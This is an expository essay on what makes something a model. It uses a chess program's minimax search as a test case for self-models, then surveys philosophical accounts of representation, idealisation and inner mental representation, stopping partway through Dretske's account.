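# What counts as a model: lossy representation, cheap approximation and self-models

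## The question, and the chess program that raises it

A model stands in for something else, called its target, so that a person or a machine can learn about the target by working with the model. The standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include billiard balls that stand in for the molecules of a gas and a hydraulic apparatus that stands in for an economy. People also use the word for things inside a mind or a machine. A driver has a model of the road beyond the next bend, and a robot may have a model of its own arm. A model whose target is the system that contains it is usually called a self-model.

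Philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers agree on many examples of models but disagree about what makes them models. Much of the disagreement is about lost information. A map leaves out nearly everything about a country, and a replica that left out nothing would seem to be a second country rather than a map. Leaving things out may be part of what makes something a model, or models may leave things out only because the people who build them have limited time, money and paper.

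Chess programs are convenient for testing such ideas because anyone can read the code of an open-source program and follow each step it takes to reach a move. One of those steps looks much like the program using a smaller version of itself.

### An exchange from 2012

In *Self awareness*, posted on 22 February 2012 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, Dmytry (2012) asked why people treat self-awareness as profound when nobody finds it profound that a dog is aware of the food in its bowl. One commenter answered that the word covers both consciousness, which nobody can explain, and having any sort of model of oneself, which many simple machines have. The argument about chess that followed concerns models of oneself and barely involves consciousness.

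Another commenter described what such a model is good for. Someone watching animals cross a frozen pond sees the ice break under the large ones and hold under the small ones. If they can think of themselves as an animal of a certain weight, they can tell without stepping on the ice whether it will hold them. The commenter's test for a model is whether it lets its owner know some things "without trying them".

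A participant in the thread replied that machines can pass such a test easily. An autopilot with a built-in flight simulator can try out each command in simulation before sending it to the real aircraft. The simulation could even include the autopilot itself, so that it could keep the aircraft out of situations from which it could not recover. The participant judged this system to be about as smart as a brain-damaged fruit fly, and admitted that real autopilots are generally connected to a simulator only during development.

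The same participant thought chess programs were an even purer case. To test a move, a program makes it in memory, works out the opponent's reply, then its own next move, and so on. On this view, the program uses itself as a model of itself and, with the colours reversed, of its opponent.

Another commenter objected that the board position and the tree of planned moves are more like a body or a world than a self. In the commenter's view, the closest thing a chess program has to a self would be the character of its playing algorithm, such as how aggressive it is, whether it favours captures or slow manoeuvring, and whether it tends to play the Four Knights Game (an opening in which both sides bring out both knights early). The commenter knew of programs that tracked such traits, but of none that did so recursively, accounting for how the opponent's play would change if the program's own settings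 changed.

The defender of the self-model asked why the algorithm itself should not count as the self. The program has a model of the algorithm, which is the program itself computing two ply less deep, where a ply is one move by one player. Its model of the opponent is the program itself computing one ply less deep, for the other colour.

The critic was hesitant to call these "models of any kind" because they contain no abstraction of either the program's internal state or the opponent's. The same algorithm just runs again from a different starting position. The critic conceded that two copies of one program playing each other might count as having perfect models of each other, but only by accident. The defender replied that the models are not perfect, because the inner run looks fewer moves ahead.

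To judge that answer a reader has to know what the inner run does.

### Minimax search

A classical chess program chooses its move by minimax search, which looks ahead assuming that each side will pick what is best for itself. Suppose the program has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The numbers show how good each resulting position is for the program, and higher is better.

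| Program's move | Position after one reply | Position after the other reply | What the opponent will allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |

The program plays A because the worst position that can follow it is worth 3. Move B could lead to the best position in the table, worth 9, but the opponent chooses the reply and will pick the position worth 2. The method is named for this calculation, which takes the maximum over the program's moves of the minimum over the opponent's replies.

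This tree is two plies deep. For a deeper one the program repeats the procedure, and a programmer can write the whole of it as a function that calls itself. Let V(s, d) be the value of position s, for whichever player is about to move, after a search of d plies. Then:

- V(s, 0) = e(s), a score that the program gives the position without looking further;
- V(s, d) = the largest value of −V(s′, d − 1), where s′ runs over all the positions that one legal move from s can produce.

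If the game is already over at s, the program uses the actual result. The minus sign is there because what is good for one player is equally bad for the other. In the example, the opponent after move A faces positions worth −3 and −5 from the opponent's side and takes −3, which is worth 3 to the program. The program thus uses a single function for both players, which is what the defender meant by calling the opponent's model an adapted self-model.

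If a program could follow every line to the end of the game, it would not need the score e. It would label the final positions as wins, losses and draws, then work backward to label the starting position. Ernst Zermelo published the theorem behind this idea in a 1913 article on chess (New Savanna, 2026). Under the theorem, if a game of this type cannot end in a draw, one player must have a strategy that forces a win. Chess allows draws, so it is also possible that each player can force at least a draw.

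The difficulty is the size of the tree. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so there are 400 lines after two plies. If the number of moves stayed at 20 (it usually grows), there would be 160,000 lines after four plies, 64 million after six and 25.6 billion after eight. The settings of one small hobby engine reflect this growth. Its programmer, writing on the blog null program (2011), gave the default depth as four plies, called six reasonably fast on the hardware of the time, and recommended eight for patient users. Stronger engines search much deeper, partly by skipping branches that cannot affect the choice. In the table above, once a program has scored A at 3 and found the reply that reduces B to 2, it can skip the 9.

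Skipping branches lets the program search deeper, but it still has to stop at some depth, usually before the game is over, and score the position it has reached. It does this with the evaluation function, the e in the formula. A crude evaluation function adds up the pieces, at 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts a little for weaknesses such as two pawns of one colour on the same file.

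Chess programs have combined search with an evaluation function from the start. Alan Turing and David Champernowne's Turochamp of 1948 used minimax search and a hand-written evaluation function (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025, *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*). By 2015, the evaluation functions of leading engines ran to thousands of lines of hand-written pattern recognisers (Lai, 2015, *Giraffe*). Lai's own engine instead learned its evaluation function by playing against itself.

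### What the inner run leaves out

A chess program that searches six plies tries a move, then runs a five-ply search from the opponent's side to find the reply. To find its own next move after that reply, it runs a four-ply search, which is the defender's "2 ply less deep". When its next turn actually comes, the program searches six plies again, and it may not play the move that the four-ply search predicted.

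The gap is easy to see in a smaller program that searches three plies and so predicts its own second move with a one-ply search. Suppose that in a position two plies ahead, its queen can take a pawn defended by another pawn. The one-ply search counts a gain of one point for the pawn and stops, so the program predicts that it will capture. When it reaches that position on the real board, it searches three plies, finds that the opponent can take the queen, and counts a net loss of eight points. It therefore plays a different move, so the one-ply search predicted the program's own behaviour incorrectly.

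The defender was therefore right on the narrow point. The same holds when the program plays a copy of itself, because it predicts the copy's reply with a search one ply shallower than the one the copy will make.

But the critic's complaint was about abstraction, and an imperfect duplicate need not be abstract. The inner run keeps every piece on its exact square and uses the same rules and evaluation function, with less lookahead. The critic's own proposal, a record that a program is aggressive and likes the Four Knights Game, discards nearly everything about how the program computes, but it would still give some guidance about positions that nobody has searched. Both leave something out, but whether cutting a calculation short is the relevant kind of loss depends on what models are for, and nobody in the thread settled that.

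The defender suggested sharpening the case by hiding part of the board, so that each player sees only the squares their pieces attack. In ordinary chess both players see the whole board, so neither has much private information for the other to model. With part of the board hidden, each side has secrets and has to guess what the other knows. The defender thought this made no fundamental difference, but the critic was ready to call a program self-aware, though "with a very simple self", if it tracked its own state and drew inferences about what its opponent knew of it. The critic also expected this to be hard to do well, and remarked that computer players in strategy games nearly always ignore such limits on what each side can see.

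Programs roughly like this now exist. Zhang and Sandholm built Obscuro, the first program to play better than any human at Fog of War chess, a variant in which players do not see the whole board. Obscuro keeps a list of every position compatible with what it has seen, usually up to a million of them. On each turn it draws a random sample of at most a few hundred and builds a game tree from these and from its earlier calculations. It then looks for an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain much by changing strategy alone. It drops from the older part of the tree any position that, as far as Obscuro can tell, the opponent has ruled out. This leaves roughly the positions that the opponent might still believe to be the real one, which makes bluffing possible. In a match of 1,000 games against the best earlier program, Obscuro scored 85.1%.

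So a chess program can reason about what its opponent may believe, including what the opponent may believe about the program's own knowledge, without any record of anyone's temperament or favourite openings. The critic offered traits and private knowledge as two marks of a real self-model, and a program can have private knowledge without traits.

### Copy, approximation and model

Part of the quarrel comes from running together several ways in which one system can stand in for another.

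A copy is a duplicate that keeps everything relevant about its target. If you install a chess program on a second computer with the same settings, the second installation is a copy of the first. You can use it to find out anything about how the first one plays, but this takes as much computation as running the first. Similarly, Runestone Academy's *What is this a Model of?* argues that realism in scientific models is a virtue up to a point, but that detailed models are harder to work with and analyse, and eventually it becomes easier to experiment on the system itself.

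An approximation is something whose outputs are close to the target's, whether or not it works in a similar way. For example, the evaluation function's score approximates the value that a much deeper search would return, but the function calculates it by counting pieces, without examining any future moves. Nothing inside the function corresponds to the lines of play that the deeper search would examine.

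People usually expect a model to do more than produce outputs close to those of the thing it models. In the hydraulic apparatus, water flows and collects somewhat as money does, and an economist can open a valve and watch what follows. Because parts of the apparatus correspond to parts of the economy, it can handle cases that nobody has tried yet. Definitions of a model differ on how much correspondence it needs and whether it must also leave something out.

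The inner run of a chess program could arguably be called a copy, an approximation or a model. It uses the same code as the outer run, which suggests a copy. Its choices come close to those of the full search but sometimes miss, as an approximation's would. The program also uses it to find out what would happen after a move without making the move, which was the thread's test for a model.

### Being a model and having one

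A system is a model of a target if its states mirror the target's states, and it has a model of the target if its own states can be read as beliefs about the target. A clockwork planetarium is a model of the solar system because its brass balls move in step with the planets. It doesn't have a model of the solar system, because nothing in the clockwork amounts to a belief about where Mars is. If a wheel slips, the visitor ends up mistaken, not the planetarium. An astronomer who has learned the orbits does have a model of the solar system, and can be wrong about where Mars is.

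The critic's remark about twin programs depends on this difference. Two identical programs mirror each other almost perfectly, so an observer could use either as a model of the other, even if neither held any information about its twin and they had never played. The defender made the stronger claim that a single program contains a model of itself and uses it when choosing a move.

We can ask what makes something a model for a person who uses it, and also what makes an inner state a model for the system that contains it. In the first case, the user's purposes can help determine what stands for what and how much error is tolerable. A programmer, for example, can read the search tree as a forecast of how the program will play, much as a visitor reads the planetarium. The second case is different because nobody inside the chess program interprets the four-ply search as "what I would do next".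 If that search represents the program's later choices, the reason must lie in how the program works or how it came to work that way.

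## Definitions of a model

Most definitions of a model mention the person who uses it. One of the shortest comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research. In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), he wrote that one object, A*, is a model of another, A, for an observer B to the extent that B can get answers from A* to the questions B has about A.

Minsky called this relation "inherently ternary", meaning that it always involves a model, a target and an observer. We can't define A* as a model of A just by saying that it shares A's essential features, because which features are essential depends on the observer's purpose. For an engineer with a wind tunnel, the essential feature of an aircraft is the shape of its wings, and for a museum visitor it may be the paintwork. Minsky concluded that a definition that leaves out the observer's intentions is either circular or ambiguous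 about what "essential" means.

The words "to the extent that" make modelling a matter of degree. If A is part of the world, getting an answer from A means doing an experiment. A* is a good model for B if, on the questions that matter to B, the answers B gets from A* mostly agree with those B would get from A. A* may therefore be good for one purpose and useless for another. For example, a chess program's four-ply search is a fair model of its later six-ply search for a programmer who wants to know which move the program will choose, but a poor one for a programmer who wants to know how long the six-ply search will take.

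Minsky's definition doesn't require a model to leave anything out. An exact duplicate of A could be used to answer any question about A correctly, so it would be the best possible model. The definition also covers approximations that work differently from A. A printed tide table, for example, is a model of a harbour for a sailor who asks only about high water.

### Projections and copies

Other writers make loss part of the definition. Kühne (2005), in *What is a Model?*, a paper for software engineers, starts from three features that Herbert Stachowiak required of a model in a German book of 1973:

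- mapping: a model has an original on which someone has based it;
- reduction: it reflects only a relevant selection of the original's properties;
- purpose: someone can use it in place of the original for some end.

The third feature, like Minsky's definition, includes an observer. Kühne sums up the other two by calling a model a projection, which implies that something is projected and some information is lost, as when a hand casts a shadow.

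A copy is therefore not a model. Kühne argues that if you build a second car that matches the first in every detail and drive it into a wall, you have run a real crash test rather than a simulation. The copy doesn't save resources, as a model usually does, but it also avoids a model's usual inaccuracy.

Kühne illustrates the drawback with an electrician who wants to match three switches downstairs to three light bulbs in the attic in as few trips upstairs as possible. The electrician reasons that a switch is either on or off and a bulb is either lit or dark, so one trip is not enough to tell three bulbs apart. Two trips allow four sequences (lit both times, lit then dark, dark then lit, dark both times), which is enough to give each switch its own, so the electrician concludes that two trips are the minimum.

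The electrician's model left out the heat of the bulbs, which makes one trip enough in a real attic with old-fashioned bulbs. The electrician can turn on the first switch, wait a few minutes, turn it off, turn on the second and go upstairs. The lit bulb belongs to the second switch, the warm dark bulb to the first and the cold dark bulb to the third.

The two-trip method works in the real attic, but the electrician was wrong to conclude that nothing quicker exists. That follows only if a bulb has no noticeable features besides being lit or dark. Leaving out the heat did no harm until the electrician treated the list of features as complete.

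Kühne wants to keep the reduction requirement partly for practical reasons. Software engineers had started to call programs models, and some were tempted to add tests and transformations, but a word that applies to nearly everything is of little use in conversation. The requirement seems to conflict with engineers' use of "metamodel" for the definition of a modelling language, since a language definition ought to be complete. Kühne therefore separates token models, such as a road map on which each dot stands for one city, from type models, such as a diagram that records only that streets connect cities. A language definition is a type model of everything that people can write in the language. This keeps the requirement but makes it less clear, since the definition may omit nothing about the language itself and leave out only the particulars of what people write in it.

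### Three conditions

Philosophers of science usually treat models as one kind of representation, alongside maps, photographs and graphs, and ask what makes one thing represent another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016, revised May 2026) lists conditions that an answer should meet. The discussion below relies mainly on three of them.

People must be able to draw conclusions about the target by reasoning about the representation. Chris Swoyer called this surrogative reasoning in 1991. *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* (Contessa, 2007) gives the example of the London Underground, whose logo and map both stand for the network. A traveller who wants to get from Holborn to Finsbury Park needs the map to work out the route.

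A definition of a model must also allow for misrepresentation. A 1930s map of the Underground shows no direct line from Euston to Oxford Circus, although the Victoria line now connects them. The map is wrong about today's network, which it could not be unless it still represented that network. Someone who knows how old the map is can still plan many journeys with it.

Finally, representation has a direction. A photograph of the cracks in an aircraft's wing represents the wing, but not the other way around.

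The encyclopedia's remaining conditions concern models whose targets do not exist, such as models of the ether that physicists once thought filled space, and how mathematics applies to physical things.

### Stipulation and similarity

On the simplest account, a thing represents whatever people decide it represents. Callender and Cohen, in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation* (2006), argue that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. Two lanterns in a Boston church tower could mean to Paul Revere that British troops were coming by sea, because he had agreed on that code with a friend. For Callender and Cohen, scientific models represent things in the same way, through the minds of the people who use them. They leave the harder question of how a state of mind represents anything to the philosophy of mind.

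Stipulating that a salt shaker represents Madagascar settles which one represents the other, but nobody can learn about Madagascar by studying the shaker. If the pepper mill stands for Mozambique, a diner who sees the salt to its right might infer that Madagascar lies east of Mozambique, but that inference relies on how the objects are arranged, which the stipulation alone doesn't specify. Callender and Cohen reply that some representations are more useful than others, but that usefulness has no bearing on whether something is a representation.

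Even if they are right about the word, the difference in usefulness still needs an explanation. Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), imagines that a sheet of paper stands for the sea and two pens stand for ships. By moving the pens, one can work out that ships' paths may cross and that ships may collide. One could just as easily stipulate that the pens are the sea and the paper is the ships, but then nobody could work out anything about collisions. Brandon Boesch, in *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation* (2017), objects to stipulation for a different reason, arguing that scientists establish a representation together through the practices of their field, so one person's say-so is not enough.

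The difference between the pens and the salt shaker might be that the pens resemble their target. Resemblance would explain how people learn from models. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* describes how Mary Hesse sorts a model's features. Positive analogies are features the model shares with its target, such as the ratio of wing to tail in a model aeroplane. Negative analogies are mismatches, such as the wood the model is made of. Neutral analogies are features that nobody has checked yet, and scientists use the known resemblances to investigate them. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, but when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, the neutral analogies turned out to be negative.

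Similarity cannot be the same relation as representation, because the two have different logical properties. Nelson Goodman pointed out that similarity is symmetric, so a sitter resembles a portrait as much as the portrait resembles the sitter, but the sitter does not represent the portrait. Similarity is also reflexive, since everything resembles itself, but few things represent themselves. Goodman also observed that any two things are alike in some respect, so if similarity were sufficient for representation, everything would represent everything else.

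Limiting the comparison to relevant respects solves only the last problem. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. He denied that the ant had made a picture of Churchill, however good the likeness, because it had never seen Churchill and did not mean to draw anyone. Likewise, if two identical chess programs have never interacted, neither represents the other until someone uses it to find out what the other will do.

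Similarity also makes errors hard to explain, because a model that differs from its target in the relevant respects would fail to represent it. Ronald Giere's remedy was to include the scientist, who uses the model for a purpose and hypothesizes that it resembles the target in certain respects and to certain degrees. This hypothesis can be false, and it is about the target, so the account explains both how a model can misrepresent its target and why the model represents the target and not the reverse. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the scientist's use of the model then establishes the representation, and similarity only measures how accurate the model is. Giere conceded that people probably also use models to represent in ways that don't rely on similarity.

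### Shared structure

Several philosophers have replaced likeness with isomorphism, a more exact relation between structures. A structure, in their sense, is a set of objects and the relations among them. All that matters is which objects stand in which relations, not what the objects are or what the relations mean. Two structures are isomorphic if the objects of one can be paired one to one with the objects of the other so that a relation holds among objects in one structure exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners. On the simplest version of this account, a model represents a target if the two are isomorphic.

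An isomorphism preserves all of the target's structure, so someone who has the model and the pairing can recover every relation in the target, though not the fact that the objects are railway stations or that the relations are train services. If this account were right, losing structure would be a defect, and a model that merged two of its target's objects into one would not represent that target at all.

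The isomorphism account faces many of the same objections as the similarity account. Isomorphism is also symmetric and reflexive. It leaves open which target a model has, because very different things can share a structure. For example, a pendulum has the same mathematical structure as a certain electric circuit, and the inverse-square law of gravity has the same form as the law for the force between electric charges. Bernhard Riemann and other mathematicians studied non-Euclidean geometry long before Einstein used it to describe spacetime, but Riemann is not credited with discovering general relativity. A model that gets a single relation wrong is not isomorphic to its target, so this account also does not distinguish a bad representation from no representation.

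Some structuralists therefore use weaker mappings. A homomorphism preserves relations but can map several objects in the target to one object in the model, so detail can be lost, as when a map shows a station with six platforms as one dot. It also generally holds in one direction only. However, everything still has a homomorphism to itself, and weaker mappings do not obviously help with models that distort their targets. For example, physicists represent a gas as a system with infinitely many particles and the Sun as a perfect sphere, and neither model comes from merging or dropping parts of its target.

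A target such as a population of rabbits is not itself a mathematical structure, so someone has to say which relations among the rabbits count as its structure. The mathematician Max Newman's 1928 objection to Bertrand Russell's view of what we can learn about the world from physics shows why this matters. Suppose a model has three objects, a, b and c, and a relation R that holds only from a to b and from b to c. We can pair these objects, in order, with any three things in the world, such as a spoon, a bridge and the Moon. If we then define a relation S that holds only from the spoon to the bridge and from the bridge to the Moon, the pairing is an isomorphism.

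The same construction works for every structure and every collection with the right number of members. If "the target has this structure" means only that some relations on the target match those in the model, then the claim is true of anything with enough parts. A structuralist can avoid this by specifying the relations, such as the causal ones or those that appear in a scientist's data. But structure alone does not determine which relations are meant, and later structuralists mostly accept that a user has to specify them. Bas van Fraassen, for example, holds that things represent only insofar as people use, make or take them to represent something as being a certain way.

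### Inference and interpretation

Because definitions of a model often refer to its user, some philosophers start with what the user does. R. I. G. Hughes divided the user's activity into denotation, demonstration and interpretation. For instance, Galileo studied motion with a geometrical figure whose lines denote physical quantities. He could use geometry to demonstrate something about the figure, then interpret the result as a claim about moving bodies. Hughes thought most theoretical models work roughly like this, but he did not present the three activities as a definition.

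According to Suárez, A represents B only if A's "representational force" points to B and competent, informed people can draw specific inferences about B from A. An object's force is its capacity to lead such people to think of the target, and it depends on how they use the object. A spiral staircase can represent a spring for one person and DNA for another. The account satisfies all three conditions, since force has a direction and the conclusions people draw can be false. Suárez denies that there is anything deeper to find and does not try to give sufficient conditions.

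Contessa objects that this leaves people's ability to learn from models as mysterious as fortune-telling, and proposes that the ability comes from interpreting the model. In the usual case, the user takes the model to denote the target, and each relevant object, property and relation in the model to denote exactly one in the target. Rules of inference follow from these pairings. On the Underground map, a coloured line joins the circle for Holborn to the tab for Bethnal Green, so a traveller may infer that a direct train runs between them.

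Contessa calls an inference valid if it follows the rules and sound if its conclusion is also true. Travellers who use the 1930s map today can therefore make valid inferences that are not sound, which is what misrepresentation means on this account.

The drawback is that almost anything can represent almost anything. Suppose someone applies Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom to a hockey puck on a frozen pond, with the electron standing for the puck and the nucleus for the ice. They can then validly infer that the puck has a negative charge and orbits the ice. Contessa accepts that this is a representation, though an entirely unfaithful one, and argues that we already treat serious theories the same way. If a scientist proposed a model in good faith and all its consequences turned out to be false, we would still call it a model of its target, though a bad one.

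Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord have tried to define representation by justified inference alone, without assuming that the model denotes anything. Sartori replies in *Smugglers of reference* that they still rely on denotation implicitly, because nobody can infer anything about a target from a model without first taking the model, or its parts, to stand for that target.

*The Turn of the Valve* (Frigg and Nguyen, 2017) gives the most detailed account, which keeps denotation and adds to it. Its main example is the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a hydraulic model of an economy. An interpretation makes the machine a model by pairing selected properties of the machine with economic ones and setting a scale. In one of Bill Phillips's examples, a cubic inch of water corresponds to 100 tons of a commodity. At this stage the machine does not have to represent any actual economy, just as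 an architect's model of a hotel is still a hotel model if nobody builds the hotel.

Frigg and Nguyen tell a story, which they advise readers to take with a pinch of salt, about economists at Guatemala's central bank in 1953. An American company had threatened to stop buying Guatemalan chicle gum, and the economists wanted to know how this would affect the country. They closed the valve for exports and watched the flow marked "income" fall. For the machine to represent Guatemala's economy in this way, four things have to hold:

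- The machine denotes the Guatemalan economy.
- It exemplifies a fall in income after a fall in exports, which means that it has this property under the interpretation and that the economists single the property out. The machine is also made of Perspex, but they ignore that.
- A key converts the property into one that an economy might have. Because the machine had a margin of error, for example, the economists could read an interest rate of x as a range of 4% either side of x.
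- They impute the converted property to Guatemala, rightly or wrongly.

The DEKI account is named after denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. The key is the most original part, since it lets users draw modest conclusions from an unrealistic model. Sartori gives the example of Vito Volterra's equations for predators and prey, in which anything that kills both species raises the proportion of prey. The equations helped explain why predatory fish became relatively more common in the Adriatic when the First World War interrupted fishing. But no real fish population follows the equations, so a careful user converts "the proportion rises" into "the proportion becomes more liable to rise".

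Critics of DEKI say that it cannot separate justified inferences from unjustified ones. Its defenders answer that a model supplies a hypothesis, and that the evidence for it has to come from outside the model. The account is also nearly as permissive as Contessa's. Frigg and Nguyen accept that in principle any object can be any model, but they stress that users lose most of their freedom once they have fixed the interpretation, since the economists cannot choose what the water does when they close the valve.

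### Is loss necessary?

A map as large as the country it depicts would still leave out most of what is true of the country. Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges both wrote about mapmakers who produce such a map, which people then abandon. Contessa remarks in a note that even Carroll's map would not allow its user to infer every truth about the territory, such as what the people living there had for breakfast. The map is useless because it is enormous, which has little to do with completeness, so the stories do not show that a model without loss would be pointless.

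A true copy, such as a second installation of a chess program, is a better test. A programmer might run it overnight against a thousand opponents to look for weaknesses in the first installation. The copy meets the three conditions. The programmer is using surrogative reasoning, the way the programmer uses the copy gives it a direction, and the conclusion could be false if someone had changed a setting without the programmer's knowledge. The copy is an excellent model by Minsky's definition, but by Kühne's it is not a model, and the programmer has simply tested the program.

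Even this case can be said to involve some loss, because on Frigg and Nguyen's account a model exemplifies only the properties that its users single out, and the programmer ignores the colour of the second computer's case. But people select properties in this way whenever they use anything as a model. Kühne needs a stronger kind of loss, in which the model itself lacks properties of the original.

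Losing information is not enough to make something a model. The ant's trail preserves almost nothing of Churchill, but that does not make it a model of him.

Calling models lossy also covers only what they leave out. Callender and Cohen write of models' "sins of omission and commission", meaning that models lack features that the world has and have features that the world lacks. For example, a standard model of inheritance in a population of rabbits adds a falsehood by assuming infinitely many rabbits, so that chance cannot affect which genes spread. *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (Stuart and Kozlov, 2024) reports that Martin Thomson-Jones proposed to call the omission of a truth "abstraction" and the assertion of a falsehood "idealization". Sanchez Dorado writes in *Abstraction as Strategy* that an abstract model gives an incomplete image of its target, and an idealised model gives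 a partly false one.

Comparing a model with its target does not always show which of the two the model involves, because that depends on how users interpret it. The London Underground map shows no station called Louvre Rivoli, and under the usual interpretation a traveller may infer that London has no such station. The map also shows no staircases, but nobody infers from this that the stations lack stairs. Leaving out a real station would therefore amount to a falsehood, while leaving out the stairs does not. The electrician misinterpreted a model that left out heat, reasoning as if the bulbs had none either.

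Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, draws a further distinction using the example of a body falling through thin air. If the body has unit mass and starts from rest, its speed after t seconds is (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the friction. When k is small and the fall has just begun, the simpler formula gt is close to the true speed. With g at 9.8 and k at 0.1, gt gives 9.8 metres per second after one second, while the true speed is 9.3. After ten seconds, it gives 98, while the true speed is 62.

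Norton uses "approximation" narrowly, for an inexact description of the target. In this sense, the formula gt is an approximation if we use it to describe the body in the air. It becomes part of an idealisation if we use it to describe an imaginary body that falls in a vacuum, and let that body stand in for the real one. An idealisation thus introduces a second system, which may have unexpected properties. If you stretch a ball of radius 1 in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches about 2.36. The infinite cylinder to which the series leads has a ratio of 2, so it is a poor idealisation of a very long ellipsoid, even though 2.36 is a good approximation of that ellipsoid's ratio.

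*Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best idealised models in science cannot be split into a part that is true of the target and a false part that can be discarded, because their distortions run through the whole model. *Deidealization* makes the related argument that modellers cannot reverse an idealisation just by putting the missing detail back. If these arguments are right, such models differ from a shadow or a shrunken photograph, which loses detail but is accurate in what it keeps.

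### What a definition can settle

A symmetric relation cannot, on its own, give representation a direction, and Newman's construction is a proof that holds whatever anyone decides to call a model. Such results show what someone must accept to keep each definition. Someone who insists that models must be isomorphic to their targets must deny that the 1930s map represents today's Underground. Examples such as Putnam's ant rely instead on how readers already use the word "represent", so they have less force for someone willing to use it differently.

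Whether to call a perfect copy a "model" is largely a matter of choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the word "highly ambiguous", and logicians use it to mean an interpretation that makes a set of axioms true. Norton says that the definitions in his paper are stipulations and that he does not mind which names people use, provided they notice when a second system has been introduced. Kühne likewise wants a boundary that will help engineers understand one another. An engineer who has to distinguish simulations from real tests has good reason to exclude copies. Excluding them would be odd for someone who asks how much one system can reveal about another, because a perfect copy reveals the most.

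The dispute about the chess program's inner search is partly of this sort. The critic wanted abstraction, as Kühne does, while the defender's test was close to Minsky's, and each could have granted the other's point if they had used separate words for the two ideas. But someone would still have to examine the program to find out how the inner search affects the move it plays, and whether it would play worse if that search stopped matching its later choices.

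## When an inner state represents something

Visitors to a planetarium take the brass balls to stand for planets. Only a few scientists interpret the activity in a rat's brain in a similar way, and rats found their way home long before there were scientists. So if some of that activity is a model of the rat's surroundings, something other than a user's purpose must determine what it stands for and what would count as a mistake.

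### A small-scale model in the head

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik argued that thought is a kind of modelling. An engineer designing a bridge turns the bridge and its loads into numbers or other symbols, derives further symbols from them, and turns the result back into a prediction about the real bridge. Craik pointed out that some machines go through the same three steps.

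One example is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor. Suppose the moon raises the water in a harbour 2 metres above its average level every 12.4 hours, and the sun adds 0.7 metres every 12 hours. In the machine, one pulley moves up and down in the moon's rhythm and another in the sun's, and a cord running over both adds their movements. When the rhythms coincide, the machine gives a high tide of 2.7 metres. About a week later they oppose each other, and it gives 1.3 metres. The pulleys combine the two rhythms as the sea does, though they look nothing like it, whereas a printed tide table only lists the results.

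Craik called a physical system a model of a process if it has a similar "relation-structure", meaning that it works the same way in the respects that matter at the time. He expected every model to break down somewhere, because it lacks some of the target's properties or has extra ones. He valued models because they are cheaper, faster or more convenient than the real thing. The designers of the liner Queen Mary, for example, used a small model in a tank because testing plans on full-size ships would have cost too much.

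An animal with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could likewise try out alternatives in its head and react to dangers before they arrived. Craik admitted that there was little anatomical evidence for this. His definition also covers too much, because similar relation-structures are common in nature. For example, he noted that a draining pool and an electrified cat's fur losing its charge follow parallel courses, but neither is a model of the other in any useful sense. He thought such cases lack anything like sense organs and nerves.

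### Ramsey's challenge

In the mid-1980s, William Ramsey was a graduate student in San Diego, where researchers developing neural networks described the networks' parts as representations. When Ramsey asked how the parts functioned as representations, he often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?"

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) poses what he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who calls an inner state a representation has to explain what it does as a representation that a mere link in a causal chain would not do. The explanation cannot rely on a little interpreter inside the head, because the interpreter's own representations would then need explaining. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) draws out two requirements for a good answer. It should fit things that people ordinarily call representations, such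 as maps, and it should not count nearly everything as a representation or exclude states that scientists usefully describe as representations.

Ramsey thinks detectors fail the challenge. A detector (he calls it a receptor) is a state that reliably occurs when some condition holds, such as the bending of a thermostat's metal strip when the room warms up. Facchin gives the example of a gun's firing pin in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*. When the pin touches the bullet, someone has probably pulled the trigger, and gunsmiths include the pin because of this connection. But we can understand how a gun fires without saying that the pin represents the trigger.

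Ramsey contrasts detectors with structural representations, which guide behaviour because relations among their parts match relations in the target. He imagines two driverless cars on an S-shaped road. The first has rods at its sides, and when something beside the road pushes a rod inwards, the car steers away from it. The second contains a groove with the same curves as the road. As the car advances, a rudder slides along the groove and steers the front wheels. Neither car has a mind, but the second works rather like a driver with a map. If someone recut the groove in the wrong shape, the car would leave the road.

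Ramsey concluded that older theories that treat the mind as a symbol-processing computer describe representations, because their symbols are often parts of inner simulations. He thought that most theories based on neural networks describe only detectors. Robert Rupert and others think he dismissed detectors too quickly, and Rupert doubts that a scientific term has to match its everyday meaning.

### Function and error

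Before Ramsey, philosophers had mostly tried to explain how an inner state could be about something, and so could be wrong about it. Fred Dretske started with indication. On his later definition, a state V indicates a condition T if T is more probable given V than it is in general (P(T|V) > P(T)).

Suppose that 30% of the butterflies in a meadow are poisonous, and that 90% of those that trigger a certain state in a jay's brain are poisonous. The state then indicates poisonous butterflies. A jay that falls ill after eating one learns to avoid whatever triggers the state. Because the state came to control the jay's behaviour by indicating poisonous butterflies, indicating them is now its function. When a harmless butterfly with similar wings triggers the state, it fails to perform that function, and the jay avoids a butterfly it could have eaten safely.

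This account allows for error, but it does not always settle what a state represents. The jay's state indicates a certain wing pattern even more reliably than it indicates poison. If the state's function is to indicate the pattern, the jay has made no mistake about the harmless butterfly.

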